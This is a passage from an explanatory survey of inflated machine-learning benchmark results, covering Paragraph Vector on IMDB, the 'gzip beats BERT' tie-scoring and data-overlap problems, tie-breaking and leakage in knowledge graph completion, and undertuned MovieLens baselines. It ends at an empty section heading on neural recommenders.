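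The method is still useful. Lau and Baldwin (2016), in *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec with Practical Insights into Document Embedding Generation*, noted that others, including Mikolov, had struggled to reproduce the original results. They tested Doc2Vec on two other tasks and found that it performed robustly when trained on a large outside collection of text. The IMDB problem also leaves open whether the 2014 paper's two other experiments, on single sentences and on search results, are reliable.

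Le's known response to the problem is the advice about hierarchical softmax. In *Document Embedding with Paragraph Vectors* (2015), Dai, Olah and Le called the film review result encouraging but "rather narrow". They then tested whether the vectors placed related Wikipedia articles and related scientific papers close together.

### Where the 92.58% went

The 2014 results influenced software before they reached many comparison tables. *Doc2vec tutorial*, the first gensim guide, by Řehůřek and Emerick, made DM the default because it had "performed noticeably better in the paper". Every later replication in the table that compared DM with DBOW found DBOW better, so for a time users who kept the default settings probably got the weaker method. Řehůřek also noted in the guide that he hadn't been able to get reasonable results from Doc2Vec on Wikipedia.

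One reader of the guide wanted to sort more than ten million emails by topic. He commented that he was astounded by the 7.42%, next to 32.58% for latent Dirichlet allocation, and that he would probably have to add Doc2Vec to his process. He also asked which computers to buy for it. The 32.58% was itself a copied score for a baseline that Maas and colleagues ran with default settings in 2011.

Researchers who knew of the objection used the lower score. Li and colleagues repeated the objection in a footnote and listed Paragraph Vector at 88.73%, crediting the measurement to Mesnil and colleagues. Based on that figure, they wrote that document vectors still could not beat counts of short word sequences on long reviews, which is false if 92.58% is right. They also claimed the best single-model score, 92.14%, so they too benefited from the lower figure.

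Other researchers took the number from the original paper, or from someone who had. Liu, Suen and Ormandjieva (2017), in *A Novel Way of Identifying Cyber Predators*, built a system to find sexual predators in online chats and used IMDB as a side test of its sentence vectors. Their method scored 83.2%, and their table lists 92.7% for Le and Mikolov without comment. The published score doesn't round to 92.7%, so the figure also contained a small copying error.

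The most recent example is in the corrected version of the 2019 paper, which dates from 2022 or later. Thongtan and Phienthrakul replaced their own three inflated scores and left Paragraph Vector at 92.58%. The same table includes one score credited to Mesnil and colleagues and one to Li and colleagues, the two groups that had objected to the 92.58%. At 88.73%, Paragraph Vector would drop from the middle of the table to the bottom.

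The objection was easy to miss because it is in a footnote to a paper about combining classifiers, and neither the title nor the abstract suggests a problem with Paragraph Vector. Mesnil and colleagues posted the paper in December 2014, and the footnote was there by 2015 at the latest, since Li and colleagues cite the objection. Readers who copy the 91.87% from the paper's results table have no reason to read the footnote, and those who look up Paragraph Vector go to Le and Mikolov's paper, which still gives the original number.

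## The 2023 claim that gzip beats BERT at text classification

In July 2023 a paper at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, reported that gzip, a file compression program, could classify texts in several languages better than BERT. Bloggers were discussing a flaw in the paper's scoring within weeks, whereas most readers of the Paragraph Vector paper never heard the objection to it.

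### A file compressor as a classifier

gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with short references to where they occurred before. Two texts on the same subject tend to share words and phrases, so they take up less space when compressed together. Zhiying Jiang, the paper's lead author, gives an example in the blog post *gzip+kNN*. A sentence about a tiny flying robot and a sentence about a gold medal each compress to 72 bytes. Joined to another sentence about a flying robot, the first comes to 122 bytes and the second to 130.

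Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, turned this into a distance between two texts x and y, an existing measure called the normalized compression distance:

NCD(x, y) = (J − S) / L

Here J is the compressed size of the two texts joined together, and S and L are the smaller and larger of their sizes when compressed separately. J − S is roughly the extra space one text needs when the compressor already has the other. Dividing by L keeps long texts from looking distant merely because they are long. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026), in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, illustrate the distance with short strings. "ababa" and "babab" compress to 4 bytes each and 5 together, so their distance is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. "abcefg" takes 5 bytes alone and 8 together with "ababa", so their distance is (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80.

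To classify a new text, the program computes its distance to every training text, finds the k nearest, and picks the label that most of them have. This method, called k-nearest neighbours (kNN), needs no training, but the comparisons take time. Using eight processor cores, Jiang and colleagues needed half an hour for one news dataset and six days for the largest dataset.

The 2023 paper compared gzip with BERT on twelve datasets. BERT was more accurate on all seven ordinary English benchmarks. The headline claim concerned the other five, chosen because BERT had not been pretrained on such text: news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili, short Filipino messages collected to track dengue fever, and Chinese news in romanised spelling (SogouNews). On these, gzip led BERT by between 1.9 and 5.3 percentage points. With only five labelled examples per class, the lead was much larger, for example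 54.1% against 38.6% on the Kirundi news.

### Scoring a tie

Jiang and colleagues set k to 2 throughout, so the vote was tied whenever the two nearest neighbors had different labels. The reported accuracy therefore depends on how ties are scored. They counted a tie as correct if either label was right.

Suppose a headline's correct label is "business" and each of its two nearest neighbours is labelled either "business" or "technology". The table gives the credit for each of the four possible cases under three rules.

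| Nearest | Second nearest | Either label counts | Nearest decides | Coin toss (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Business | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Business | Technology | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Technology | Business | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Technology | Technology | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy if all four are equally common | | 75% | 50% | 50% |

If the distance were useless and the neighbours were drawn at random from two classes of equal size, the four cases would be equally common and the method would score 75%.

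Only someone who already knows the answer can apply the lenient rule. This makes it a form of data leakage, like the IMDB bug of 2019, because the test labels help to settle the prediction. (Ties can also inflate ranking metrics, as the next section explains.)

When exactly one of the two neighbours is right, the lenient rule always counts the answer as correct, while a coin toss would be correct half the time. On AG News, a benchmark with 7,600 English test headlines, the lenient rule gives 93.7% accuracy and a coin toss gives 86.3% on average. The 7.4-point gap is half the share of headlines with exactly one right neighbour, so there were about 1,120 such headlines.

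The paper prints its method as 14 lines of Python, which return a single label for each text without access to the correct answer. The full program that Jiang and colleagues released used a more lenient rule, counting a text as correctly classified if any of the tied labels was right. Anyone who ran the printed lines would therefore have got lower scores than the paper's tables report.

### Two re-evaluations

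Ken Schutte raised the problem in July 2023 in a blog post titled "Bad numbers in the 'gzip beats BERT' paper?". *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023), a blog summary of the paper dated 26 July, recounts his argument. When k = 2, the two nearest neighbours either agree, or they disagree and the classifier usually picks the nearer one's label. Both cases give the same answer as k = 1, so any gain must come from how the classifier handles ties.

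He also rewrote the method and published the code as *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*. When he counted a text as correct if either neighbour had the right label, his scores came within 0.2 points of the published ones on nine of the twelve datasets. This is good evidence that the lenient rule produced the published figures. The largest mismatch was on Ohsumed, a set of medical abstracts, where he got 48.1% and the published figure was 52.1%. When he used only the nearest neighbour (k = 1), accuracy fell by 2.2 to 13.7 points on every dataset except the Filipino one.

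On AG News, Schutte's k = 1 score was 87.6%, which would move gzip from third to eleventh of the fourteen methods in the paper's table. Using more neighbours helped a little, but even with 35 or 51 he got no more than 89.8%.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, calculated the scores under both kinds of rule. He called the lenient scores optimistic. His realistic score is the average of the optimistic score and a pessimistic one that counts every such tie as wrong, which is the accuracy to expect if a coin toss decides each tie. He also reported scores for k = 1. The table gives his results as percentages, without the Filipino data. He took the BERT scores from Jiang and colleagues.

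| Dataset | BERT | gzip, optimistic | gzip, coin toss | gzip, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20News | 86.8 | 68.5 | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| Ohsumed | 74.1 | 48.4 | 33.1 | 36.2 |
| R8 | 98.2 | 95.4 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| R52 | 96.0 | 89.2 | 83.3 | 85.1 |
| Kinyarwanda news | 83.8 | 89.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Kirundi news | 87.9 | 90.5 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| Swahili news | 89.7 | 92.7 | 84.2 | 85.0 |
| Mean | 88.1 | 82.0 | 73.0 | 75.4 |

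BERT beats gzip on all seven datasets under either realistic rule. Gzip's accuracy falls most on Ohsumed, by 15.3 points with a coin toss. On 20News, a set of newsgroup posts in 20 categories, gzip was already 18.3 points behind BERT in the published table, and the gap grows to 30.5 points under realistic scoring. Opitz did not test SogouNews, but Schutte got 95.1% on it with k = 1, just below the 95.2% that the paper reports for BERT. These results leave the Filipino dataset as the only one of the five in the headline claim where gzip could still beat BERT.

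Jiang and colleagues wrote that they had tuned the neural networks on the test set, so the copied BERT scores are probably somewhat too high. That could matter on the Kinyarwanda news, where BERT leads gzip with k = 1 by only 0.3 points, but it can't account for gaps of 20 or 30 points.

Opitz also objected that counting words works better than compressing files, which would hold even if the ties had been scored properly. He replaced the compression distance with a measure of how many words two texts share, and this beat gzip on five of the seven datasets under the coin-toss rule. A linear classifier trained on word counts averaged 87.8%, almost as good as BERT. On the three African-language datasets it scored 88.9%, 89.9% and 89.9%, above BERT each time. Jiang and colleagues had included a word-count classifier in their English comparison, where it beat gzip on 20News by 14.2 points, but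 they left it out of the table behind the headline claim.

### The same texts in training and test

The Filipino result had a different fault. Jiang and colleagues list 4,000 training texts and 500 test texts for this dataset. When Schutte loaded the data with their code, he got 4,015 texts for training and the same 4,015 for testing. Opitz also found this, attributed it to a data loading issue, and printed his Filipino scores in brackets.

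The nearest neighbour of each test text was therefore the text itself, with the correct label. With k = 1, gzip scored 99.9%. With k = 2 and ties broken at random, it scored only 85.1%, because the second neighbour was an unrelated message that often had a different label. If the first neighbour is always right, the second has the right label about 70% of the time, which is a rough estimate of the method's accuracy when it can't look up the answer.

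Every method in the comparison had the same advantage. BERT, for example, was trained on the texts it was then tested on and scored 97.9%. The Filipino results therefore don't obviously favour gzip, but they don't show which method classifies new messages better.

Schutte also counted texts that appear in both the training and test sets of the other datasets. In the Kirundi news, 631 of the 698 distinct test articles (90.4%) are also in the training set, compared with 23.8% in the Kinyarwanda news. The remaining datasets had almost no overlap. A nearest-neighbour method ought to do very well on copies, yet gzip got only 85.8% on the Kirundi news with k = 1. Some copies probably have different labels from their originals.

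### The lead author's reply

Jiang answered the critics in the online discussion of the code and again, five months after publication, in *gzip+kNN*. Jiang argued, among other things, that the paper's Appendix C disclosed the rule for ties. The appendix says that for all the methods without training "we report the maximum possible accuracy getting from the experiments". But that sentence doesn't mention ties, and a reader could easily take it to mean the best of several runs.

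The rule also applied to the two other nearest-neighbour methods in the tables, which used ready-made word or sentence vectors, so the comparison among the three was fair. BERT and the other trained networks give a single answer per text, so they had no ties to benefit from.

Jiang also disputed critics' claim that the paper reported "top-2 accuracy", the share of texts for which the right label is among a model's two best guesses. The objection is correct for k = 3. If a sports text has neighbours labelled technology, technology and sports, the paper's rule marks it as wrong because technology has the majority, whereas top-3 accuracy marks it as right. But at k = 2, the only value in the paper's tables, the rule gives the same number as checking whether either neighbour has the right label.

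The value k = 2 came from a rule of thumb, the square root of the number of training examples, applied to the experiments with five examples per class. Jiang explained that breaking ties at random would have made the scores unstable and raised the number of few-shot runs from 85 to 425. But using the nearer neighbour's label to break ties requires no extra runs, and neither does computing the average, as Opitz did.

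Jiang conceded that leaving out the random and minimum results was a mistake, called the method "overhyped", and published new results with random ties. In the new results on the full datasets, gzip was best only on SogouNews, competitive on the Kinyarwanda and Swahili news, and bad on the Kirundi news and a corrected version of the Filipino data. These results do not support the claim that gzip beats BERT on all five datasets. Even the SogouNews lead is doubtful, since Schutte's 95.1% for gzip is below the 95.7% that the paper gives for one of its neural networks.

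The few-shot results held up better. With five examples per class and ties broken at random, *gzip+kNN* reports that gzip still beat every other method in the comparison on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, the Swahili news, it lost only to a version of BERT pretrained on 104 languages. This would be useful because labelled examples are scarce in these languages. Opitz confirms the result only in part. With ties broken at random, his gzip scores beat BERT's on the Kinyarwanda news (26.6% against 24.0%) but were well behind on the Kirundi news (27.7% against 38.6%).

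The tie rule is unlikely to explain all of this disagreement. Breaking ties at random can at most halve an optimistic score, and 27.7% is only just over half of the published 54.1%. For both figures to come from the same experiment, both neighbours would have to be right in only about 1% of cases. The experiments probably differed in some other way, perhaps in which five examples they drew. Scores vary a lot between draws, and the paper's margin of error for BERT on the Kirundi news is almost 10 points either way.

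With five examples per class, the word-count classifier scored 46.1% on the Kinyarwanda news, 59.6% on the Kirundi and 63.9% on the Swahili. These scores are higher than even the inflated gzip scores, which makes the question less pressing.

### Why it took only weeks

*Less is More* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a preprint posted in December 2022, had already reported the same gzip scores on the seven English benchmarks and made the same claim about BERT. The July 2023 conference version kept the gzip scores but raised several scores for one baseline, a recurrent neural network, in one case from 27.1% to 48.1%. No objection seems to have appeared in the seven months between the two versions.

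The paper then became famous. Opitz noted that its code repository collected more than 1,500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) within a few days, while posts about the paper got thousands of likes on Twitter. "gzip beats BERT" is a surprising claim that anyone with some programming experience can understand.

Checking the claim took little computing power. The method needs no graphics processors, and Schutte's version processes the whole Kirundi dataset in about a minute on a laptop. In his newsletter *Flashier Attention, Gzip Classifiers*, the researcher Sebastian Ruder credited the release of the paper's code with making the follow-up work possible.

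It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. The 2023 abstract linked to the code and the 2022 abstract did not, so publicity and easy access to the code came at the same time. The IMDB case suggests that public code isn't enough without publicity. Thongtan and Phienthrakul's code was also public, and its last step needed just as little compute, but the mismatched files went unnoticed for almost three years.

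### What later readers find

Unlike the IMDB paper, the paper by Jiang and colleagues had no revision or erratum listed in the ACL Anthology as of February 2026. Its abstract there still includes the claim that gzip outperforms BERT on all five datasets. The description of its software package, *Code for Paper*, also omits the tie rule and the Filipino data. An author's concession is on a personal blog, where readers following a citation are unlikely to find it.

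In *Low-Resource Fast Text Classification Based on Intra-Class and Inter-Class Distance Calculation*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a faster classifier that also uses compression and compared it with gzip. Their method breaks ties using the nearest neighbour's label, which they say avoids the "accuracy inflation" in the 2023 paper.

*Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (2024) cites the 2023 paper as showing that gzip is competitive with BERT when there are few training examples. That claim is too broad even on the original figures. With five examples per class on AG News, Jiang and colleagues reported 58.7% for gzip and 80.3% for BERT, and the lenient tie rule had already raised gzip's score.

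## Knowledge graph completion: inflated ranks from tied scores and leaked test data

Ties also inflated scores in knowledge graph research, as they had in the gzip paper's nearest-neighbour voting. Several models shared the faulty scoring rule, and one also had a test data leak.

### Ranking the missing entity

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Roman Jakobson, born-in-city, Moscow). Large graphs such as Freebase, a database of general facts, and WordNet, which links English words by meaning, are missing many triples. Knowledge graph completion models are built to predict them.

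To test a model, researchers hide one entity in a known fact, as in (Roman Jakobson, born-in-city, ?), and have the model score every entity in the graph as a possible answer. They sort the candidates by score and record the hidden entity's rank. Each test fact gives two questions, one with the tail hidden and one with the head hidden. Some questions have several true answers, so before ranking, researchers remove every other candidate that would complete a known fact.

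Two metrics summarise the ranks r₁ to rₙ over n questions:

mean reciprocal rank (MRR) = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) / n

Hits@10 = (number of questions with a rank of 10 or better) / n

MRR and Hits@10 can rank the same two models in opposite orders. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) compares a model that ranks three answers 1st, 2nd and 50th with one that ranks them 2nd, 2nd and 5th. The first has a higher MRR (0.51 against 0.40) but a lower Hits@10 (67% against 100%). MRR depends heavily on first places. Moving an answer from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.5 to the sum of reciprocal ranks, while moving one from rank 50 to rank 10 adds 0.08.

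### Facts stored in both directions

The two benchmarks in this section, FB15k-237 and WN18RR, replaced FB15k (from Freebase) and WN18 (from WordNet), whose training data revealed many test answers. The older benchmarks date from 2013 and record many facts in both directions. If the training set contains (cat, hypernym, feline), meaning that "feline" is the broader term, a model can answer the test question (feline, hyponym, ?) just by learning that one relation reverses the other.

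Toutanova and Chen noticed the leakage in 2015. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, put it at 81% for FB15k and 94% for WN18. To show how much it mattered, they wrote a program that only looked for pairs of inverse relations. It matched the state of the art on both datasets, according to the survey *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020).

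Toutanova and Chen removed the inverse relations from FB15k to make FB15k-237, which has 14,541 entities and 237 relations. Two years later, Dettmers and colleagues did the same to WN18 to make WN18RR, which has 40,943 entities and 11 relations. The new datasets are much harder but still have flaws. The same survey notes that 212 entities in the WN18RR test set never appear in its training set, which leaves about 6.7% of the test facts that no model can reasonably predict. WN18RR also kept four relations that are their own reverse, which let a rule-based system score 35% on the NLP-progress leaderboard page *Relation Prediction*.

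### The correct answer goes first

Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2020), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, noticed that the published scores of some neural models had improved far more on one benchmark than on the other. They compared these models with ConvE, the neural model from Dettmers and colleagues' 2017 paper. ConvKB, from *A Novel Embedding Model for Knowledge Base Completion* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017), had an MRR 21.8% higher than ConvE's on FB15k-237 but 42.3% lower on WN18RR. CapsE, a 2019 model from an overlapping team, had an MRR 60.9% higher than ConvE's on FB15k-237 but 3.4% lower on WN18RR.

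The cause was a large number of identical scores. In one FB15k-237 question, ConvKB gave 8,520 wrong candidates the same score as the right one. On average, 125 candidates tied with the right answer for ConvKB and 278 for CapsE, compared with 0.002 for ConvE. Sun and colleagues trace the ties to ReLU, a standard neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. On FB15k-237, it zeroed 87.3% of the values in ConvKB and 92.2% in CapsE, but 41.1% in ConvE. With so few nonzero values left, many different triples end up with identical values at the model's last step.

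The ties would have had little effect on the ranks under a neutral tie-breaking rule. But the evaluation code for these models took the correct answer out of the list and put it back at the front, ahead of every candidate with the same score. Its rank was therefore one more than the number of candidates with a strictly better score.

If the correct answer ties with 1,000 wrong candidates and nothing scores higher, it can rank anywhere from 1 to 1,001, depending only on how the program orders the tied candidates.

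| Rule for ties | Rank | Reciprocal rank | Chance of a place in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer first | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Random order | 501 on average | 0.0075 on average | 1.0% |
| Average of the tied ranks | 501 | 0.0020 | 0% |
| Correct answer last | 1,001 | 0.0010 | 0% |

The 501 is the average of the ranks from 1 to 1,001. The average reciprocal rank under random order is higher than 1/501 because the few draws near the top have much larger reciprocals than the rest.

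Sun and colleagues point out that a model giving every triple the same score, and so providing no information, gets a perfect result if the correct answer is placed first among tied candidates. They recommend ordering them randomly, because someone choosing among equally rated candidates could only guess.

### Published and corrected scores

Sun and colleagues ran each team's own code with its own settings and varied how ties were broken. When they placed the correct answer first among tied scores, they got an MRR of 0.407 for ConvKB and 0.511 for CapsE on FB15k-237. These are close to the published 0.396 and 0.523, so simply re-running the code would have seemed to confirm both results. The table compares the published scores with those obtained when ties were broken at random, averaged over five runs. It also includes a third model, KBAT, although its main fault was a different one.

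| Benchmark | Model | Published MRR | Corrected MRR | Published Hits@10 | Corrected Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| FB15k-237 | ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.243 | 51.7% | 42.1% |
| FB15k-237 | CapsE | 0.523 | 0.150 | 59.3% | 35.6% |
| FB15k-237 | KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 | 62.6% | 33.1% |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.43 | 0.444 | 52.0% | 50.3% |
| WN18RR | ConvKB | 0.248 | 0.249 | 52.5% | 52.4% |
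| WN18RR | CapsE | 0.415 | 0.415 | 56.0% | 55.9% |
| WN18RR | KBAT | 0.440 | 0.412 | 58.1% | 55.4% |

On FB15k-237, all three models went from well above ConvE to well below it.

The November 2019 preprint gave CapsE a corrected mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.032 and Hits@10 of 5.7% on FB15k-237, but the July 2020 conference version raised these to the figures in the table. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*, a survey that ran its own tests, supports the later figures. It gave tied candidates their average rank and measured an MRR of 0.160 for CapsE. Across five datasets, it found that only the results for ConvKB, CapsE and CrossE depended on how ties were ranked.

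The effect of tie-breaking is less clear-cut on WN18RR. ConvKB's MRR and Hits@10 hardly change, but its mean rank is 1,696 when the correct answer is placed first among tied candidates and 3,433 when ties are ordered randomly. Most of the ties that affect its ranks are probably far down the list, where they barely change the reciprocal rank.

Dai Quoc Nguyen, ConvKB's lead author, disputed the criticism in the GitHub discussion *a problem in the eval.py*. He said the rule that equal scores share a rank came from an early version of the program, which filled up batches with copies of the correct triple that had to rank equally. Another user replied that every triple in the current list was unique, so a model that scored everything 0 would do best under that code. Nguyen also called the re-evaluation unfair for not mentioning that the issue, he said, arose only on FB15k-237. The re-evaluation's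 conference paper covers WN18RR in an appendix, and ConvKB has many ties there too, but Nguyen is right that ConvKB's two headline scores on that dataset were sound.

In June 2020 Nguyen posted a new version of ConvKB on GitHub, written in a different programming framework, and argued that the ties did not occur in it. It scored 0.302 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.243 for the old code, so the re-evaluation may have somewhat understated the method's performance. The new score is still below ConvE and far below 0.396. The new version is also built on OpenKE, a shared toolkit. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction Methods* (Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues, 2020) lists OpenKE among the programs that put the correct answer first when scores tie, so the 0.302 is reliable only if ties really had become rare.

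### The test facts in KBAT

*Learning Attention-based Embeddings for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (Nathani, Chauhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced KBAT, which builds each entity's vector from its neighbours in the graph and uses ConvKB as its last layer. It kept the rule that ranks the correct answer first among ties, but ties do not explain its score. After Sun and colleagues fixed a separate bug, KBAT scored 0.157 on FB15k-237 under every tie rule they tried.

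The separate bug leaked test facts during negative sampling, the part of training that supplies false facts for the model to learn from. Programs usually make these by swapping a random entity into a true fact. Sun and colleagues mention the leak only in a footnote and don't describe its mechanism. It could have come from the routine step of discarding swaps that sometimes turn out to be true. If the list of true facts used for this check includes the test set, the model sees almost every other combination presented as false but never a test fact, so it can learn the test answers by elimination.

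The leak must account for most of KBAT's fall from 0.518 to 0.157, since the tie rule no longer matters once the leak is removed. Sun and colleagues did not publish scores for the leaking version with tied candidates in random order, so ties may also have raised the original score. The corrected score is below the 0.290 that NLP-progress lists for TransE, a much simpler method from 2013. On WN18RR, the same fix lowered KBAT's score by only 0.028.

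### Reused code and copied scores

The faulty rule spread because researchers build on each other's code. In the discussion of ConvKB's code, one user asked whether the evaluation file was safe for methods adapted from ConvKB, and another warned that anyone who used it would have the same problem. KBAT's code has 126 forks (copies other programmers made to work on), according to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms in its entry *Learning Attention-based Embeddings for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*. It is unknown how many of these forks led to published scores.

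Hoang-Minh (2025), in *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, still built a new model on KBAT, again with ConvKB as the last layer, and reported an MRR of 0.435 on FB15k-237, nearly three times KBAT's corrected score. The higher score could reflect a real improvement or an inherited bug, and nobody seems to have checked.

Other programs shared ConvKB's rule of ranking the correct answer first among tied scores. Berrendorf and colleagues checked the published code of many projects and found the rule in at least six others besides OpenKE, including Facebook's PyTorch-BigGraph. Some programs put the correct answer last, some used the average rank, and many used whatever order the sorting routine produced. Papers usually didn't state the choice, so readers could find it only in the code. The choice makes little difference for a model with almost no ties,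 which helps explain why a generous rule could go unnoticed until ConvKB and CapsE appeared.

Later papers have copied both corrected and uncorrected scores. *A Retrieve-and-Read Framework for Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (2022) lists ConvKB at the corrected 0.243 on FB15k-237, although a note under the table attributes such results to the original papers, where the figure is 0.396. *ConvD* (2023) mixes the two in one row, with the uncorrected 0.396 for FB15k-237 and the re-evaluated 0.249 for WN18RR. A reader of that row would conclude that ConvKB beats ConvE on FB15k-237, even though the correction had appeared at a major conference three and a half years earlier.

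Leaderboards were even slower to adopt the corrected scores. In January 2026, NLP-progress ranked KBAT first on FB15k-237, with an MRR of 51.8% and Hits@10 of 62.6%. With its corrected scores, it would be last of the ten entries on both metrics. Papers With Code 2, a site built from the archive of the closed leaderboard site, has corrected entries, but it lists ConvKB's MRR as 0.309, which is the model's corrected mean rank of 309 with a decimal point added. Its CapsE entry, 0.032, comes from the superseded preprint.

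### Tie rules since 2020

Some researchers changed their practice quickly. *MLMLM* (2020), which predicts missing facts with a language model, adopted random order in September 2020, two months after the conference, even though its own method did not suffer from ties. It also left out baselines whose scores came from an incompatible protocol, which was stricter than copying the old figures with a warning. Random order was still in use in 2025, for example in *GLIDR* (2025), a system that learns logical rules. *Type-Less yet Type-Aware Inductive Link Prediction with Pretrained Language Models* (2025) calls it prevalent.

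There is still no single rule for ranking tied candidates. *Type-Less yet Type-Aware* puts the correct answer last, on the grounds that random order can still overestimate a model. The software library behind AmpliGraph's *Performance* page also puts it last. Berrendorf and colleagues prefer the average rank because random results are not always reproducible. Moon and colleagues wrongly describe the average as Sun and colleagues' proposal. The choice matters only for models with many ties, but its effect on them can be large. In the example of 1,001 tied candidates, random order gives nearly four times the reciprocal rank that the average does.

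### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Recent audits of these benchmarks mostly examine problems other than ties. Moon and colleagues compared two models that seem unaffected by ties, RotatE and RNNLogic. RNNLogic ranks more correct answers first and leads on the usual metrics, but RotatE does better from rank 2 to rank 100. RotatE was also better at most levels of entity popularity, so RNNLogic's overall lead depends on doing well with very common entities. *When Metrics Disagree* (2026) addresses the same difficulty, that a model can lead on one metric or dataset and trail on another, by testing seven formulas for combining the scores into one ranking.

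Ranking the correct answer against only a few candidates also inflates scores. Researchers who test models on entities absent from training often use just 50 random alternatives, so random guessing gets a Hits@10 of about 20%. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024) ranks the correct answer against every entity in the graph instead. NodePiece, the best model under random sampling, fell from an average Hits@10 of about 93% to 45%, and five other methods overtook it.

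Leakage has returned in a new form with models that train on a collection of graphs and then work on graphs they have not seen before. *SEMMA* (2025) evaluated one such model, ULTRA, and found that 30 of ULTRA's 54 test datasets had at least one triple from the test graph in the training collection. Many benchmarks come from the same few sources, such as Freebase and WordNet, so a fact held back for testing in one dataset may be training data in another. The overlap sometimes included the facts that the model had to predict, and sometimes only surrounding facts, which could still help the model guess.

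## Movie recommendation: baselines that were reported too low

In the cases so far, the new method's score was wrong, but in research on recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, the wrong score has often been the baseline's. This usually happens because researchers choose settings carefully for their own method and run the baseline with poor ones.

### Matrix factorization on MovieLens

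MovieLens 10M is a public set of ten million film ratings of up to five stars. Researchers hide a random tenth of them, predict the hidden ratings, and report the root mean square error:

RMSE = √( Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² / n )

A lower RMSE is better, so a baseline that someone ran badly has an error that is too high.

The standard baseline is matrix factorization, which learns a vector for every user and every film and predicts

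rating = overall average + user's bias + film's bias + (user vector · film vector)

The biases account for generous users and popular films. Training makes the squared errors on the known ratings small, with a penalty on large values in the vectors to keep the program from memorising those ratings. Whoever runs the method has to choose how many numbers each vector has, how strong the penalty is and how fast the program learns.

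*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) collects the results that papers had reported on this benchmark over about five years. Eleven new methods had errors between 0.7820 and 0.7634, all lower than those of every baseline. But the baseline scores were inconsistent. Essentially the same method appeared under two names, with errors of 0.8256 and 0.803. Bayesian matrix factorization, which averages over many sampled sets of vectors, had an error of 0.8197, although it had been the best way to train matrix factorization on an earlier benchmark. Two papers from 2016 both report exactly 0.8197, which suggests copying.

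Rendle and colleagues then ran the old methods again.

| Method | RMSE in papers on newer methods | RMSE when retuned |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, ordinary training | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorization, Bayesian | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Bayesian, with the date of each rating | – | 0.7587 |
| Bayesian, with the list of films each user rated | – | 0.7563 |
| Bayesian, with dates and films | – | 0.7523 |
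| Bayesian, with dates, films and the users who rated each film | – | 0.7485 |

The ordinary version beat four of the eleven new methods. The plain Bayesian version had an error of 0.7633, about the same as the best new method, MRMA from 2017, at 0.7634. The lower rows add techniques that were about ten years old, and each further reduced the error. Retuning the Bayesian baseline lowered its error by 0.0564, about three times the 0.0181 by which new methods had lowered the best reported error between 2013 and 2017.

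In the last three rows, the lists of films include those in the test set, though not their ratings, so the program has access to which films each user went on to rate. Rendle and colleagues disclose this and report that a stricter version did slightly worse. The result with dates alone doesn't depend on this information, and at 0.7587 it is still clearly ahead of MRMA.

The retuning was modest. For ordinary training, they tried eight combinations of penalty and learning rate on a twentieth of the training data, and the Bayesian version needed even fewer choices. They had relevant experience, though. Koren was on the team that won the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings, and Rendle wrote the software library they used. They took the eight combinations from settings that had worked in the Netflix Prize. They also had a stake in the result, since some of the methods that scored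 better after retuning were their own.

The problem had gone unnoticed despite the usual safeguards of public data, a simple protocol and, in many papers, reported standard deviations. One paper had reported a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline, but the baseline's score was wrong by about 140 times that amount. A standard deviation measures how much a result varies under one set of settings, so it can't show that the settings are bad.

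### The same method in the Netflix Prize

Netflix's own system predicted customers' ratings with an error of 0.9514, and the company offered the prize to the first team whose error was 10% lower. Teams sent in predictions, and Netflix scored them against ratings it had kept secret.

Matrix factorization was hard to run well in the contest too. A widely read 2006 blog post reported an error of 0.93 for matrix factorization on one of the test sets. By the end of the contest, teams had lowered the same basic model's error to 0.8985 on a slightly easier set. Allowing for the easier set, the improvement was about 0.025, all from better training of one method. The leading teams, which combined many models, took a year to lower their error by about 0.01, from 0.8712 to 0.8616.

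Netflix teams moved up the leaderboard by lowering their error, whether with a new method or an old one, so many people worked on old methods. On MovieLens, by contrast, researchers were rewarded with publications, and reviewers rarely count a better score for a known method as a contribution. The Netflix ranking was also more reliable, because the single models that did best there also did best on MovieLens ten years later.

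Rendle and colleagues conclude, unusually, that authors should be discouraged from running many baselines themselves, because one team can't tune them all well. They would instead have authors compare with scores that the community has tuned on standard benchmarks, which in effect means copying scores. This works only if somebody keeps improving the old entries, and nobody had an incentive to do that on MovieLens.

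### Neural recommenders against simple methods

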